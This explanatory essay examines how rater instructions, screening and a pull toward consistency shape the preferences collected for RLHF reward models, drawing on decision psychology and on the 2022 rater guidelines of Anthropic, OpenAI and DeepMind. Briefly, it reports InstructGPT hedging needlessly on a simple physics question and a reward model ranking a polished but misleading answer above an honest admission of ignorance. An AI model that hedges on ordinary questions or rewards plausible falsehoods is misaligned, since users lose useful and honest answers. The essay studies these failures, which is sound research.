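# How instructions to be consistent change the preferences human raters report

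## What a rating is assumed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mostly language models, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers use it for qualities that no formula captures, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. They ask people, called raters, to compare outputs, then train a second model on those comparisons to score new outputs without a rater. Raters seldom judge by taste alone. A developer may tell them to treat similar cases alike, write down a reason for each verdict, or score against a rubric (a list of criteria).

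Instructions to be consistent usually make ratings more regular, but it is harder to say why. The steadier ratings may measure more accurately what raters wanted all along, or they may measure something else. Which is true depends on whether raters already had a preference when they were asked. The standard training method assumes that they did, and sixty years of psychology and survey research have given reasons to doubt it.

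### How a comparison becomes a reward

A rater sees a prompt and two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics involved, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

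Raters often also record how strongly they prefer the winner. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, from a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, on which the rater has to favor one answer. Training commonly discards the strength and keeps one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. The chosen answer need not be good, only better in the rater's judgment than the alternative shown.

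Developers then build the reward model, the second model that predicts which output people would prefer. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the rewards of two answers to the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, so comparisons can show only the difference between two rewards.

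Fitting adjusts the gap between A and B in small steps. Each time a rater picks A, the procedure widens the gap in A's favour, in proportion to the probability the model had given to B winning, here 0.27. Each time a rater picks B, the procedure narrows the gap in proportion to the probability the model had given to A winning, here 0.73. These adjustments balance when A wins 73 of every 100 comparisons.

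The model assumes that each answer has one value for the rater, which stays the same from day to day, in either position on the screen, and under any wording of the question. It treats departures from these values as random, with a frequency that depends only on the gap between the two answers' values. Separate comparisons must also be consistent with each other. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A leads C by 2 and should win 88% of the time. Under this model, a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a mistake somewhere. Statisticians first developed the model for games between players, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) remark in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that it remains unclear why it should carry over to pairs of answers.

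The theoretical justification for using a single number comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms, or general rules of consistent choice. One axiom is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the standard picture is a fair approximation where one answer is plainly better, but less accurate as the questions become unfamiliar or depend on values.

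Those 73 wins in 100 could come from very different groups of raters, all giving the same fitted gap of 1. The raters might all lean towards A but choose B by mistake about a quarter of the time. Alternatively, 73 people might always want A and 27 always want B. Or 46 might firmly prefer A while the other 54 choose at random, which gives A 46 + 27 = 73 wins.

### Two bets, two orders

The best-known evidence against one stable value per option comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as this one:

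- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who has a single value for each bet should put the higher price on the one they chose. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

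| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic used algebra to test whether carelessness could explain the reversals. They assumed that everyone has one true order, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and that people slip at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If the table's four cells are a, b, c and d, reading across, then p(1 − p) must equal (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)), which is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never exceed 0.25, so true preferences plus slips of this sort could not have produced the table. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because people reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they did not.

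Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently in the two tasks. When naming a price, they start from the amount to win, $16, and adjust downwards, but not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing, and give more weight to the odds.

Economists tried hard to make preference reversals disappear. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers did eliminate them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. However, the penalties could have taught people either to express what they wanted or just to follow a pattern that stops the losses, and the result doesn't show which.

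Someone who believes in stable preferences could still attribute reversals to a systematic bias in either choosing or pricing, since the algebra rules out only unbiased errors. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the source in 1990 and found that only 10% of reversals involved circular preferences. The other 90% were disagreements between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the long shot. Slovic warns against inferring that choices reveal true preferences and prices distort them, because "overpricing" describes only the direction of the disagreement.

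Slovic thinks people often construct a preference when asked for it, especially if the options are complex or unfamiliar, rather than report a ranking they already hold. They draw on whatever considerations the question makes prominent. He quotes an old joke about three umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research supports the third umpire's view.

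The effect also appears outside gambles. In one study he reviews, people considered two highway-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives. Something similar happens when people rate model answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that in 58% of 500 comparisons, the scores given to two answers side by side were inconsistent with the scores given to each answer alone.

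### Answers without opinions

A constructed preference at least draws on something the person cares about. The political scientist Philip Converse raised the possibility that some answers don't. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analysed a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, 65% of people took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. If 30% of people held a fixed opinion and the other 70% answered at random, 65% would take the same side twice.

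Converse had a better argument than the instability of the answers alone. Answers from the first wave predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second wave did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second-wave answers should have predicted better. The pattern is what we would expect if some people never changed their opinions and the rest answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on the most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, and somewhat less well on the others. Converse later called the random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no opinion on the matter.

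Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people's true attitudes are very stable and only look erratic because survey questions are vague. Converse had anticipated a similar objection. He found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions, approaching the stability of party loyalty, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared about the topic. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply, raised a different objection, that an attitude can vary from one occasion to the next without being absent.

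Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked people in two telephone interviews, a month apart, to say what came to mind as they considered policy questions. Across both interviews, about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side. Such people have plenty of opinions but no settled way of combining them, so their answer depends on which consideration comes to mind first.

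Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to ratings. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude because the exchange contains so little to prefer. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference because a person could reasonably find the reply balanced or evasive. They admit that distinguishing the two is a matter of judgement.

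One remedy is to let people decline to answer, but Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) warn in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* that a "no opinion" box may also tempt people who do have an opinion to skip the effort of working it out.

### What "consistent" can mean

Discussions of data quality tend to conflate several properties, including consistency and agreement. Consistency means that one rater's answers fit together across repeats, rewordings and related items, while agreement means that several raters give the same answer to the same item. If one rater scores a joke at 80 today and 80 next month, and a colleague scores it at 30 both times, each is consistent but they do not agree.

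A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues give the case of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her scores reflect a real preference and may hardly change from one month to the next, which would make them reliable. But if the developer wanted to know which answers comfort a distressed user, her scores are not valid, and repeating the ratings will not reveal the problem.

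An instruction to "be consistent" can ask for any of these:

- Consistency over time: the rater gives the same verdict on the same item next week.
- Consistency across wordings: two phrasings of one dangerous request get the same harm score. A choice and a price that imply the same order belong here too, and this is where the gamblers failed.
- Consistency across presentation orders: answer A wins whether it appears first or second.
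- Consistency across related items: verdicts on different items express the same values, or obey an axiom such as transitivity.
- Consistency with a written standard: the verdict matches what a document, such as a developer's guidelines, prescribes.

Raters can conform to a written standard without having any preference, because the document supplies the answer. The other four tests at least compare a rater's own judgments with each other, though raters can also pass these by adopting a simple rule ("the shorter one wins") and sticking to it.

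### Three accounts of what an instruction does

Suppose a developer adds an instruction and A's share of the wins rises from 73 in 100 to 95. The fitted gap between the rewards grows from 1 to about 3. The ratings have become more regular, and this has three possible explanations.

On the first interpretation, the raters preferred A all along, and the instruction reduced the noise in their ratings. Achen's view of surveys best supports this. If much of the instability in people's answers comes from struggling to work out what a question means, a clearer question recovers attitudes they already had. A rater who wavers over "which is better?" may stop once she learns that "better" means "more accurate", provided she was already trying to judge accuracy.

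The second account is that the instruction led people to follow a rule instead of reporting their preference. An example comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews with eleven people who had chosen one bet but put a higher price on the other. When pressed to resolve the contradiction, nine changed at least one answer and two refused. In one transcript, a student has three times chosen a nearly certain win of 400 points over a long shot, yet priced the first bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein sells him the long shot for 550, swaps it for the bet he prefers, and buys that one back for 401, which leaves her 149 points ahead and able to repeat the trades. He understands the problem. To avoid it, he would have to price the long shot at 399 or less, and he says he would do so "Just to make myself look rational", since he would not really sell it for that. He would not be happier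 playing the long shot, either. The corrected price would be consistent with his choices but would misreport what the bet was worth to him.

On the third account, the instruction helped form a preference where none existed. Simon (2008) notes that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding. Slovic's example is a survey that asks what people would pay to protect a wetland. Hardly anyone has a figure in mind, so there is usually none for a neutral question to uncover. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore proposed in 1993 that survey designers should help people build a value deliberately, by considering each of its dimensions separately and then combining them. They compared this role to an architect's rather than an archaeologist's. People who have gone through this process may give steady answers afterwards and stand by them, even though they had no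 earlier preference for those answers to reflect or distort. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the difficulty in medicine, where a doctor who frames the options helps form the patient's preference and has to do so without dominating it.

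## What AI developers tell their raters

Much of what outsiders know about raters' instructions comes from 2022, when Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each described how they had collected ratings for a language model. Those models are long out of date, but the three companies' accounts show quite different ideas about whose judgement a rating should express.

### Anthropic leaves the words open

Anthropic gave its raters the least guidance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues wanted to test a training technique rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let raters interpret the words "as they see fit". They thought human feedback was most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules.

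Raters chatted with a model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, its most confident mistakes came from scoring a polished but misleading reply above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored an account of US presidential elections containing subtle errors above "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer." The researchers had written that account, and the reward model had trained only on text from models, which may partly explain the mistake.

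Anthropic reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. It banned a few others for very poor work. It did not select raters by whether they agreed with anyone. It also filtered the answers, dropping every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest available preference. Those hesitant judgments are probably the most likely to change if the rater sees the same pair again.

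### OpenAI writes down the priorities

OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, were much more detailed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a long excerpt, which defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" and gives examples of each. A helpful answer doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise instead of calling the matter unclear.

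When the three conflict, the guidelines usually put truth and harmlessness before helpfulness. But raters should prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the topic is high-stakes, like medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

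For the final evaluation, OpenAI told raters to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness. When it collected training data earlier, it had told them to put helpfulness first, because the alternative required deciding when a model should refuse a request, and it left that for later. A rater comparing a useful answer that contains one false claim with an accurate answer that is barely useful could correctly choose the first under the training instructions and the second under the evaluation instructions, without changing her mind about either. Neither choice shows which answer she would have preferred without instructions.

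OpenAI asked raters to reward "epistemic humility", which may be partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test this by training a second model without the instruction, and they call for more research on how different instructions affect ratings and models.

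OpenAI also replaced a question that raters found hard to answer. At first, it asked them whether an output was "potentially harmful", which required too much speculation about how someone might use it. OpenAI switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. Raters can answer these from the text alone, but Ouyang and colleagues describe them as proxies for harm.

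### DeepMind asks two questions

OpenAI's raters had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. DeepMind split the two into separate tasks for raters of its chatbot Sparrow, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. In one task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best continuation. In the other, they saw a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and tried to get Sparrow to break it. They then rated whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely" broken to "definitely" followed.

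DeepMind used 23 rules in all and fitted separate reward models to the preferences and the rule judgements. During training it put the scores on a common scale and combined them:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

A developer who collects the judgements separately can later change how much each one counts without going back to the raters. If raters give only an overall verdict, each has already made the trade-off, and nobody can tell afterwards how.

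Raters' judgements about which reply is best can also conflict with their judgements about whether a reply breaks a rule. Sparrow got no better at following its rules against giving medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest, as one of several reasons, that many of the people choosing the best reply had never done the rule task and may have picked replies that broke the rules. A rater who likes a confident answer about a medicine and chooses it has reported her preference accurately, even though DeepMind didn't want Sparrow to act on that preference.

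DeepMind also tested whether raters agree more when applying specific rules than a general one. It collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and had two raters independently judge each conversation against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general one.

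DeepMind's specific rules made ratings more consistent, but they also changed what counted as harm. The rules covered financial advice, which people looking for harm in general seldom tried to elicit, even though their instructions listed it too. In at least 19 of 566 conversations, these people also found harms that no specific rule covered, involving misinformation or information that is risky to reveal. Part of the extra agreement may therefore come from asking raters a slightly different question.

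The scoring criteria in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) separate helpfulness from safety even more strictly. Raters scoring an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 3 must ignore safety and ethics entirely. A clear, complete answer to a dangerous question should therefore score well, even if the rater strongly objects to a chatbot giving it.

### Screening does the work of an instruction

A developer can make ratings more consistent by choosing its raters carefully, without asking them to be consistent. OpenAI had applicants flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared their choices with its researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and researchers scored the replies out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6.

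DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the UK who had degrees. They did five to ten practice tasks and saw the correct answer, with an explanation, after each one. DeepMind then mixed in test questions whose answers should be obvious to anyone who understood the task, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right.

A hiring cutoff can raise raters' average agreement with the researchers without changing anyone's mind or giving anyone instructions. Suppose 100 people apply for a rating job. Sixty share the researchers' outlook and agree with them on 85% of comparisons, while the other 40 agree on 60%. The developer gives each applicant a test of 20 comparisons and hires everyone who matches the researchers on at least 15. On average, about 56 people from the first group and 5 from the second pass. Average agreement with the researchers rises from 75% among the applicants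 to about 83% among those hired.

The pass rates would be the same whether the forty were careless, in which case the test removed noise, or had a different idea of a good answer, in which case it removed their point of view. Repeating the test might help tell which, since careless people would contradict themselves more often than people who disagree. Raters who know that their job depends on matching the researchers also have a reason to answer as they think the researchers would, much as if they had been instructed to.

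When developers collect preferences in rounds, they can use each new round to correct raters whose choices no longer match what the developer wants. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data supplier as lasting about six weeks, with a delivery every week. The developer and supplier agree on detailed instructions beforehand, use the first weeks to calibrate, and expect to throw out more of the early data than the later data. Meta collected the preferences for Llama 2, its 2023 model, in 14 stages.

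The agreement figures that the three developers reported in 2022 are not directly comparable:

| Developer | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researchers with raters, on the better of two answers | about 63% | 50% |
| OpenAI | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% | about 50% |
| OpenAI | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% | about 50% |
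| DeepMind | Raters with each other, on the best of three answers | 67% | 33% |

DeepMind's 67% is lower than the 72.6% among OpenAI's screened raters, but it is further above chance because DeepMind's raters had three options. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than its screened ones did. OpenAI had hired the unscreened group to find out whether other people would also like its model, so this wasn't a controlled test of screening. Still, it shows that choosing people who agree with the researchers doesn't guarantee that they will agree with each other. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed among themselves about 73% of the time, slightly below the cutoff OpenAI set for applicants, though the task was different.

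Low agreement doesn't necessarily ruin the training data. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned only from raters. This is probably because it averaged over many people's choices, so individual mistakes partly cancelled out. Glaese and colleagues similarly point out that models in earlier projects could still learn enough from ratings with low agreement.

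### Whose judgement is it?

Whether an instruction or a screening test improves the ratings depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

Under "extension", raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A suitable question would be "Which best fits company policy?" The developer should hire people who judge as the designers would, test them against the designers' answers, and overrule them when they are wrong. It should treat disagreement between raters as mostly noise.

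Under "evidence", raters tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This might be a fact, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine. The developer then needs raters with relevant knowledge, and agreement between them is a good sign. It might also be what a community thinks, such as whether repeating a swear word from a popular song is offensive. For that, the developer needs a representative sample, and disagreement is part of the answer. If 60 people in 100 find the word offensive, the developer should record 60% and not just "offensive".

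Under "authority", raters decide on behalf of the public how the system should behave. Their verdict gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right about some independent fact. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". One person hired online doesn't have this authority. The group has to be random or representative, and the developer has to accept its decisions. Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company that writes their questions and pays their wages, since governments set up independent agencies and then leave them to make decisions. The comparison holds only if the developer also leaves the decisions to the raters.

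Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to take a position. Coyne thinks a question like this calls for authority, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy even when the answer is a matter of fact. The developer picks 100 members of the public at random, 70 of whom would want the chatbot to answer. Before they vote, the developer gives them a guideline to prefer neutral refusals on contested political topics, and 90 choose the refusal.

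If the raters' job was to apply the developer's judgement, the guideline worked, because the ratings now reflect company policy more reliably. If their job was to give evidence of public opinion, the developer has recorded 90% support for refusing when the true figure was 30%. If their job was to decide the matter on the public's behalf, the developer has made the decision itself and can still claim that the public chose. Agreement among the raters went up in all three cases, so the developer can't use it to work out which of these has happened.

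Coyne puts InstructGPT under extension, which fits the OpenAI researchers' own statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". He puts Anthropic and Sparrow under evidence. That seems right for Anthropic but less clear for Sparrow, because DeepMind wrote the rules and taught raters the correct answers to practice tasks. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' answers as a clear sign of extension.

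Coyne also thinks developers often mix the roles in ways that undermine them. OpenAI treated applicants as if they knew things the researchers didn't when it asked which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise, but it also favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers. Coyne makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's Slack channel for raters, because he thinks discussing hard cases there diluted their independent judgement. That example is weaker, since Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and hear about problems.

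Vague instructions can also lead raters to apply a mixture of standards. If a developer asks only whether an answer is "harmless", one rater may apply what she takes to be company policy, another her own views, and a third what she thinks most people believe. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. The idea is plausible, but he says researchers still need to study how instructions affect the way raters approach their task.

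None of the three developers used raters who could claim authority as a group. Anthropic got most of its data from about 20 people, OpenAI's raters were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and DeepMind's were British graduates. This is acceptable if the raters are only extending the designers' judgement, as long as the company does not then present the result as what "humans" prefer. Coyne warns that presenting it that way may make the raters or the public seem partly responsible for a harmful output, although the developer kept control throughout.

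His remedy is to collect ratings separately for each quality and choose the role raters should play in judging it. A company might settle its chatbot's tone itself, ask knowledgeable people about facts, and leave political controversies to a representative group. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts, as DeepMind did for Sparrow when it chose how to add up the scores.

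### A survey and a set of house rules

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it collects, filters and combines people's judgements and then uses the results to determine what a model may produce.

A pollster who told people which answers to regard as good would ruin the poll, whereas a social media company has to tell its moderators what to remove. In RLHF, the same instruction can look like contamination if rating is compared to polling, or like ordinary rater training if it is compared to content moderation.

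D'Alonzo and colleagues find problems with RLHF both as survey research and as content moderation. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into one answer. By the standards of survey research, current practice falls short on validity and in how developers define their target population, combine the answers and interpret them. The rules RLHF uses to moderate content also end up deep inside the model, where outsiders can hardly examine them.

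They also read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards to see how its stated reasons for its design choices had changed. They conclude that developers currently disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems reflect a range of values.

OpenAI now discloses much less about its raters than it did for InstructGPT. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI zero on disclosing where its new human data comes from, what instructions it gives the people who produce that data, and how it pays and protects them. OpenAI says only that some training data comes from users or "human trainers and researchers".

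*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual index that scores companies out of 100 for openness, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the index changed many of its questions and added new companies, but most companies it had scored before also did worse.

Companies that release their models openly disclose little more about ratings than other developers do. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Data suppliers' standard contracts often forbid publishing the data. Outsiders also don't know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

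Some developers publish what they want their models to do, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomes the document as a statement of the company's intentions, which users and regulators care about. But a statement of intent doesn't include what raters saw, who failed the screening test, or how many of those who passed would have judged differently without the guidelines.

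## How a demand for consistency carries early answers forward

An instruction to "be consistent" requires a rater's verdicts to fit together but, unlike OpenAI's guidelines, gives her no outside standard to match. She therefore has little to go on except the answers she has already given, and anything that influenced those early answers can then influence the rest.

### From the first answer to the fifth

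Early answers are partly arbitrary. Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior* that people's survey answers are imprecise because people have limited knowledge of themselves. A rater scoring an answer's helpfulness out of 100 may find anything from 40 to 70 reasonable. She still has to choose one number, and an example in the instructions or the midpoint of the scale may determine her choice.

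The rater then remembers the number she gave, or infers a rule from it, such as "I'm a harsh marker" or "I like short answers". She can then ask whether the next answer is better or worse than the last one, and by how much. This question is easier, and she may answer it well.

A rater scores five answers to one prompt, ranging in quality from A, the worst, to E, the best. She sees clearly that each letter is one step better than the letter before, and she thinks a step is worth 10 points. She has no idea what level to start from, so she gives 50 to whichever answer she reads first.

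| Reading order | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, E last | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| E first, A last | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

A careful rater could have produced either row. Both have the same ranking and the same gaps between scores, and neither contains a contradiction. But C scores 70 in one order and 30 in the other. A developer who keeps every answer scoring at least 60 would keep four answers from one row and none from the other. If the rows came from two raters and the developer pooled them, one rater's B would score higher than the other's E, although both raters think E is much better than B.

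An arbitrary scoring level does no harm if the developer only compares scores from the same rater, because it cancels out. An arbitrary rule is more dangerous. If 100 raters with no settled view about length each judged 20 pairs that differ mainly in length, and picked at random, short answers would win about half the time. But they might all start with the same practice pair, in which the short answer happens to be more accurate, and 80 of them might choose it. If everyone then sticks to what their first choice seemed to imply about length, short answers win 80% of all comparisons. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 1.4 in favour of brevity, which nobody wanted beforehand. If the raters had started with different pairs, their accidental rules might have cancelled out across the group, though each rater would still have looked perfectly consistent.

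### Why people stick to what they said

A single added question can lead people to keep a later answer consistent with their earlier one. In *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior* (2013), Falk and Zimmermann studied three surveys in which an added question changed answers to a later, related one. They had described one of these surveys in detail in *Preferences for Consistency* (2011). In that survey, 95 students at the University of Bonn read about a horrible murder and said whether they would approve of imprisoning the murderer for life, with no release. Of the 48 who answered only this question, 44 (92%) approved. The other 47 first said whether everybody, even a dangerous criminal, deserves a second chance, and 26 agreed. Only 32 of the 47 (68%) then approved of life imprisonment.

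The pull was far from total, since at least 11 students must have agreed with both statements. Another possible explanation is that the extra question simply reminded people of the case for mercy, much as Zaller and Feldman's respondents answered from whatever came to mind.

Falk and Zimmermann think people were trying to look as if they knew their own minds. Someone who does know gives the same answer each time, so a contradiction gives away that she was unsure. Their model sets this against the wish to be right. Let α be the share of people who know their own minds, and β how much a person cares about passing for one of them, compared with being right. After a second look, she thinks her first answer has a probability l of being right. Sticking to it costs her 1 − 2l in expected accuracy, while switching costs her αβ in reputation. She can therefore be expected to stick when

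αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

If half of people know their own minds and she cares equally about both things (β = 1), she will stick to an answer even if she thinks it has only a 25% chance of being right. An instruction to be consistent would presumably raise β, and so would a quality check that compares her answers to repeated items.

Falk and Zimmermann tested the idea by varying only the reward for looking consistent. Students had a minute to study a text of 1,966 letters and another minute to estimate how many were e's. They then did the same with a second text, knowing that it contained the same number of e's. Everyone earned more for accurate estimates, but 64 of the students could also win €10 if another participant picked them over a rival for a further task. That participant saw only the gap between each candidate's two estimates. Three-quarters of the participants who made this choice picked the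 candidate with the smaller gap.

The candidates anticipated this. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.37 among the 72 students with no prize to win and 0.94 among those competing for it. The average gap between the two estimates was 54 without the prize and 17 with it. Students with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate, but only when there was no prize. The prize therefore made consistency useless for identifying whose estimates were good, even if it made no one's estimates worse. A data supplier that repeats items to catch careless raters could spoil its test in the same way if it pays raters for matching answers.

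Sticking to an early answer can also make later answers less accurate. In another of their experiments, students estimated the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000 and were told that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. Only 5 of the 28 students who had already written down a guess were closer to the truth than that average. Yet the final estimates of those 28 were, on average, 512 peas further from the truth than those of students who had looked at the bowl without committing to a number. A rater who realises after 30 items that she has been too kind to confident answers could make a similar mistake by sticking to her earlier standard.

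People can carry an early answer forward even if they gave it little thought. Falk and Zimmermann asked 32 students, in the middle of a questionnaire, how much of €15 they would give to charity, and the students said €4.27 on average. When the same students later received €15 and a real chance to donate, they gave €5.38 on average, and about two-thirds gave exactly the sum they had named. Students who had not been asked the hypothetical question gave €7.63 on average.

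Falk and Zimmermann expect people to feel less pressure to be consistent when everyone can see that circumstances have changed, because changing their minds then no longer looks like weakness. A developer who announces new guidelines halfway through a project may therefore give raters an acceptable reason to drop their old habits.

### An early task can explain a later question

A more benign reason an early answer might bring later ones into line is that it shows people what the question is about. In three online studies with 1,000 people each, Kopsacheilis and Goerg (2023, *Order Effects in Eliciting Preferences*) measured patience, generosity and willingness to take risks both by asking people to rate themselves from 0 to 10 and by having them make choices about money. Half rated themselves before making the choices, and half did so after.

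The order of the two tasks changed people's answers. In the first study, which used imaginary money, people rated their generosity at 7.1 on average if they did so first, but at 5.4 if they had just decided how much to give to charity. In the second study, which used real money, people gave £3.93 out of £10 if they had already rated their generosity and £3.18 if they had not. Kopsacheilis and Goerg suggest that people like to think of themselves as generous, and that rating themselves first brings this self-image into the decision about money.

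Order also changed how closely the two measures agreed. The correlation between self-rated patience and patient choices was 0.27 when the self-rating came first and 0.49 when the choices did. Much of the extra consistency seems to have come from the money task clarifying what "patient" meant, rather than from people describing themselves to match what they had just chosen. In the third study, Kopsacheilis and Goerg clarified the patience question itself by asking about saving money rather than life in general. The correlations were then 0.38 and 0.41, too close to count as a difference. For risk, the rewording helped less, and a weak order effect remained.

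### Orderly prices around an arbitrary level

The table of five scores closely resembles data from a real experiment. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 90 students how much money they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise again. Each student had first turned three digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would accept it. Some then priced noises from shortest to longest, and others from longest to shortest.

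| Order of noises | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300, then 600 seconds | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| 600, 300, then 100 seconds | $5.16 | $3.65 | $2.01 |

Both groups asked for more money to listen to longer noises. But their first prices were similar, even though one group's first noise lasted six times as long as the other's, and each group then adjusted up or down from its first price. As a result, the price for the same 300-second noise was 50% higher in one order than in the other.

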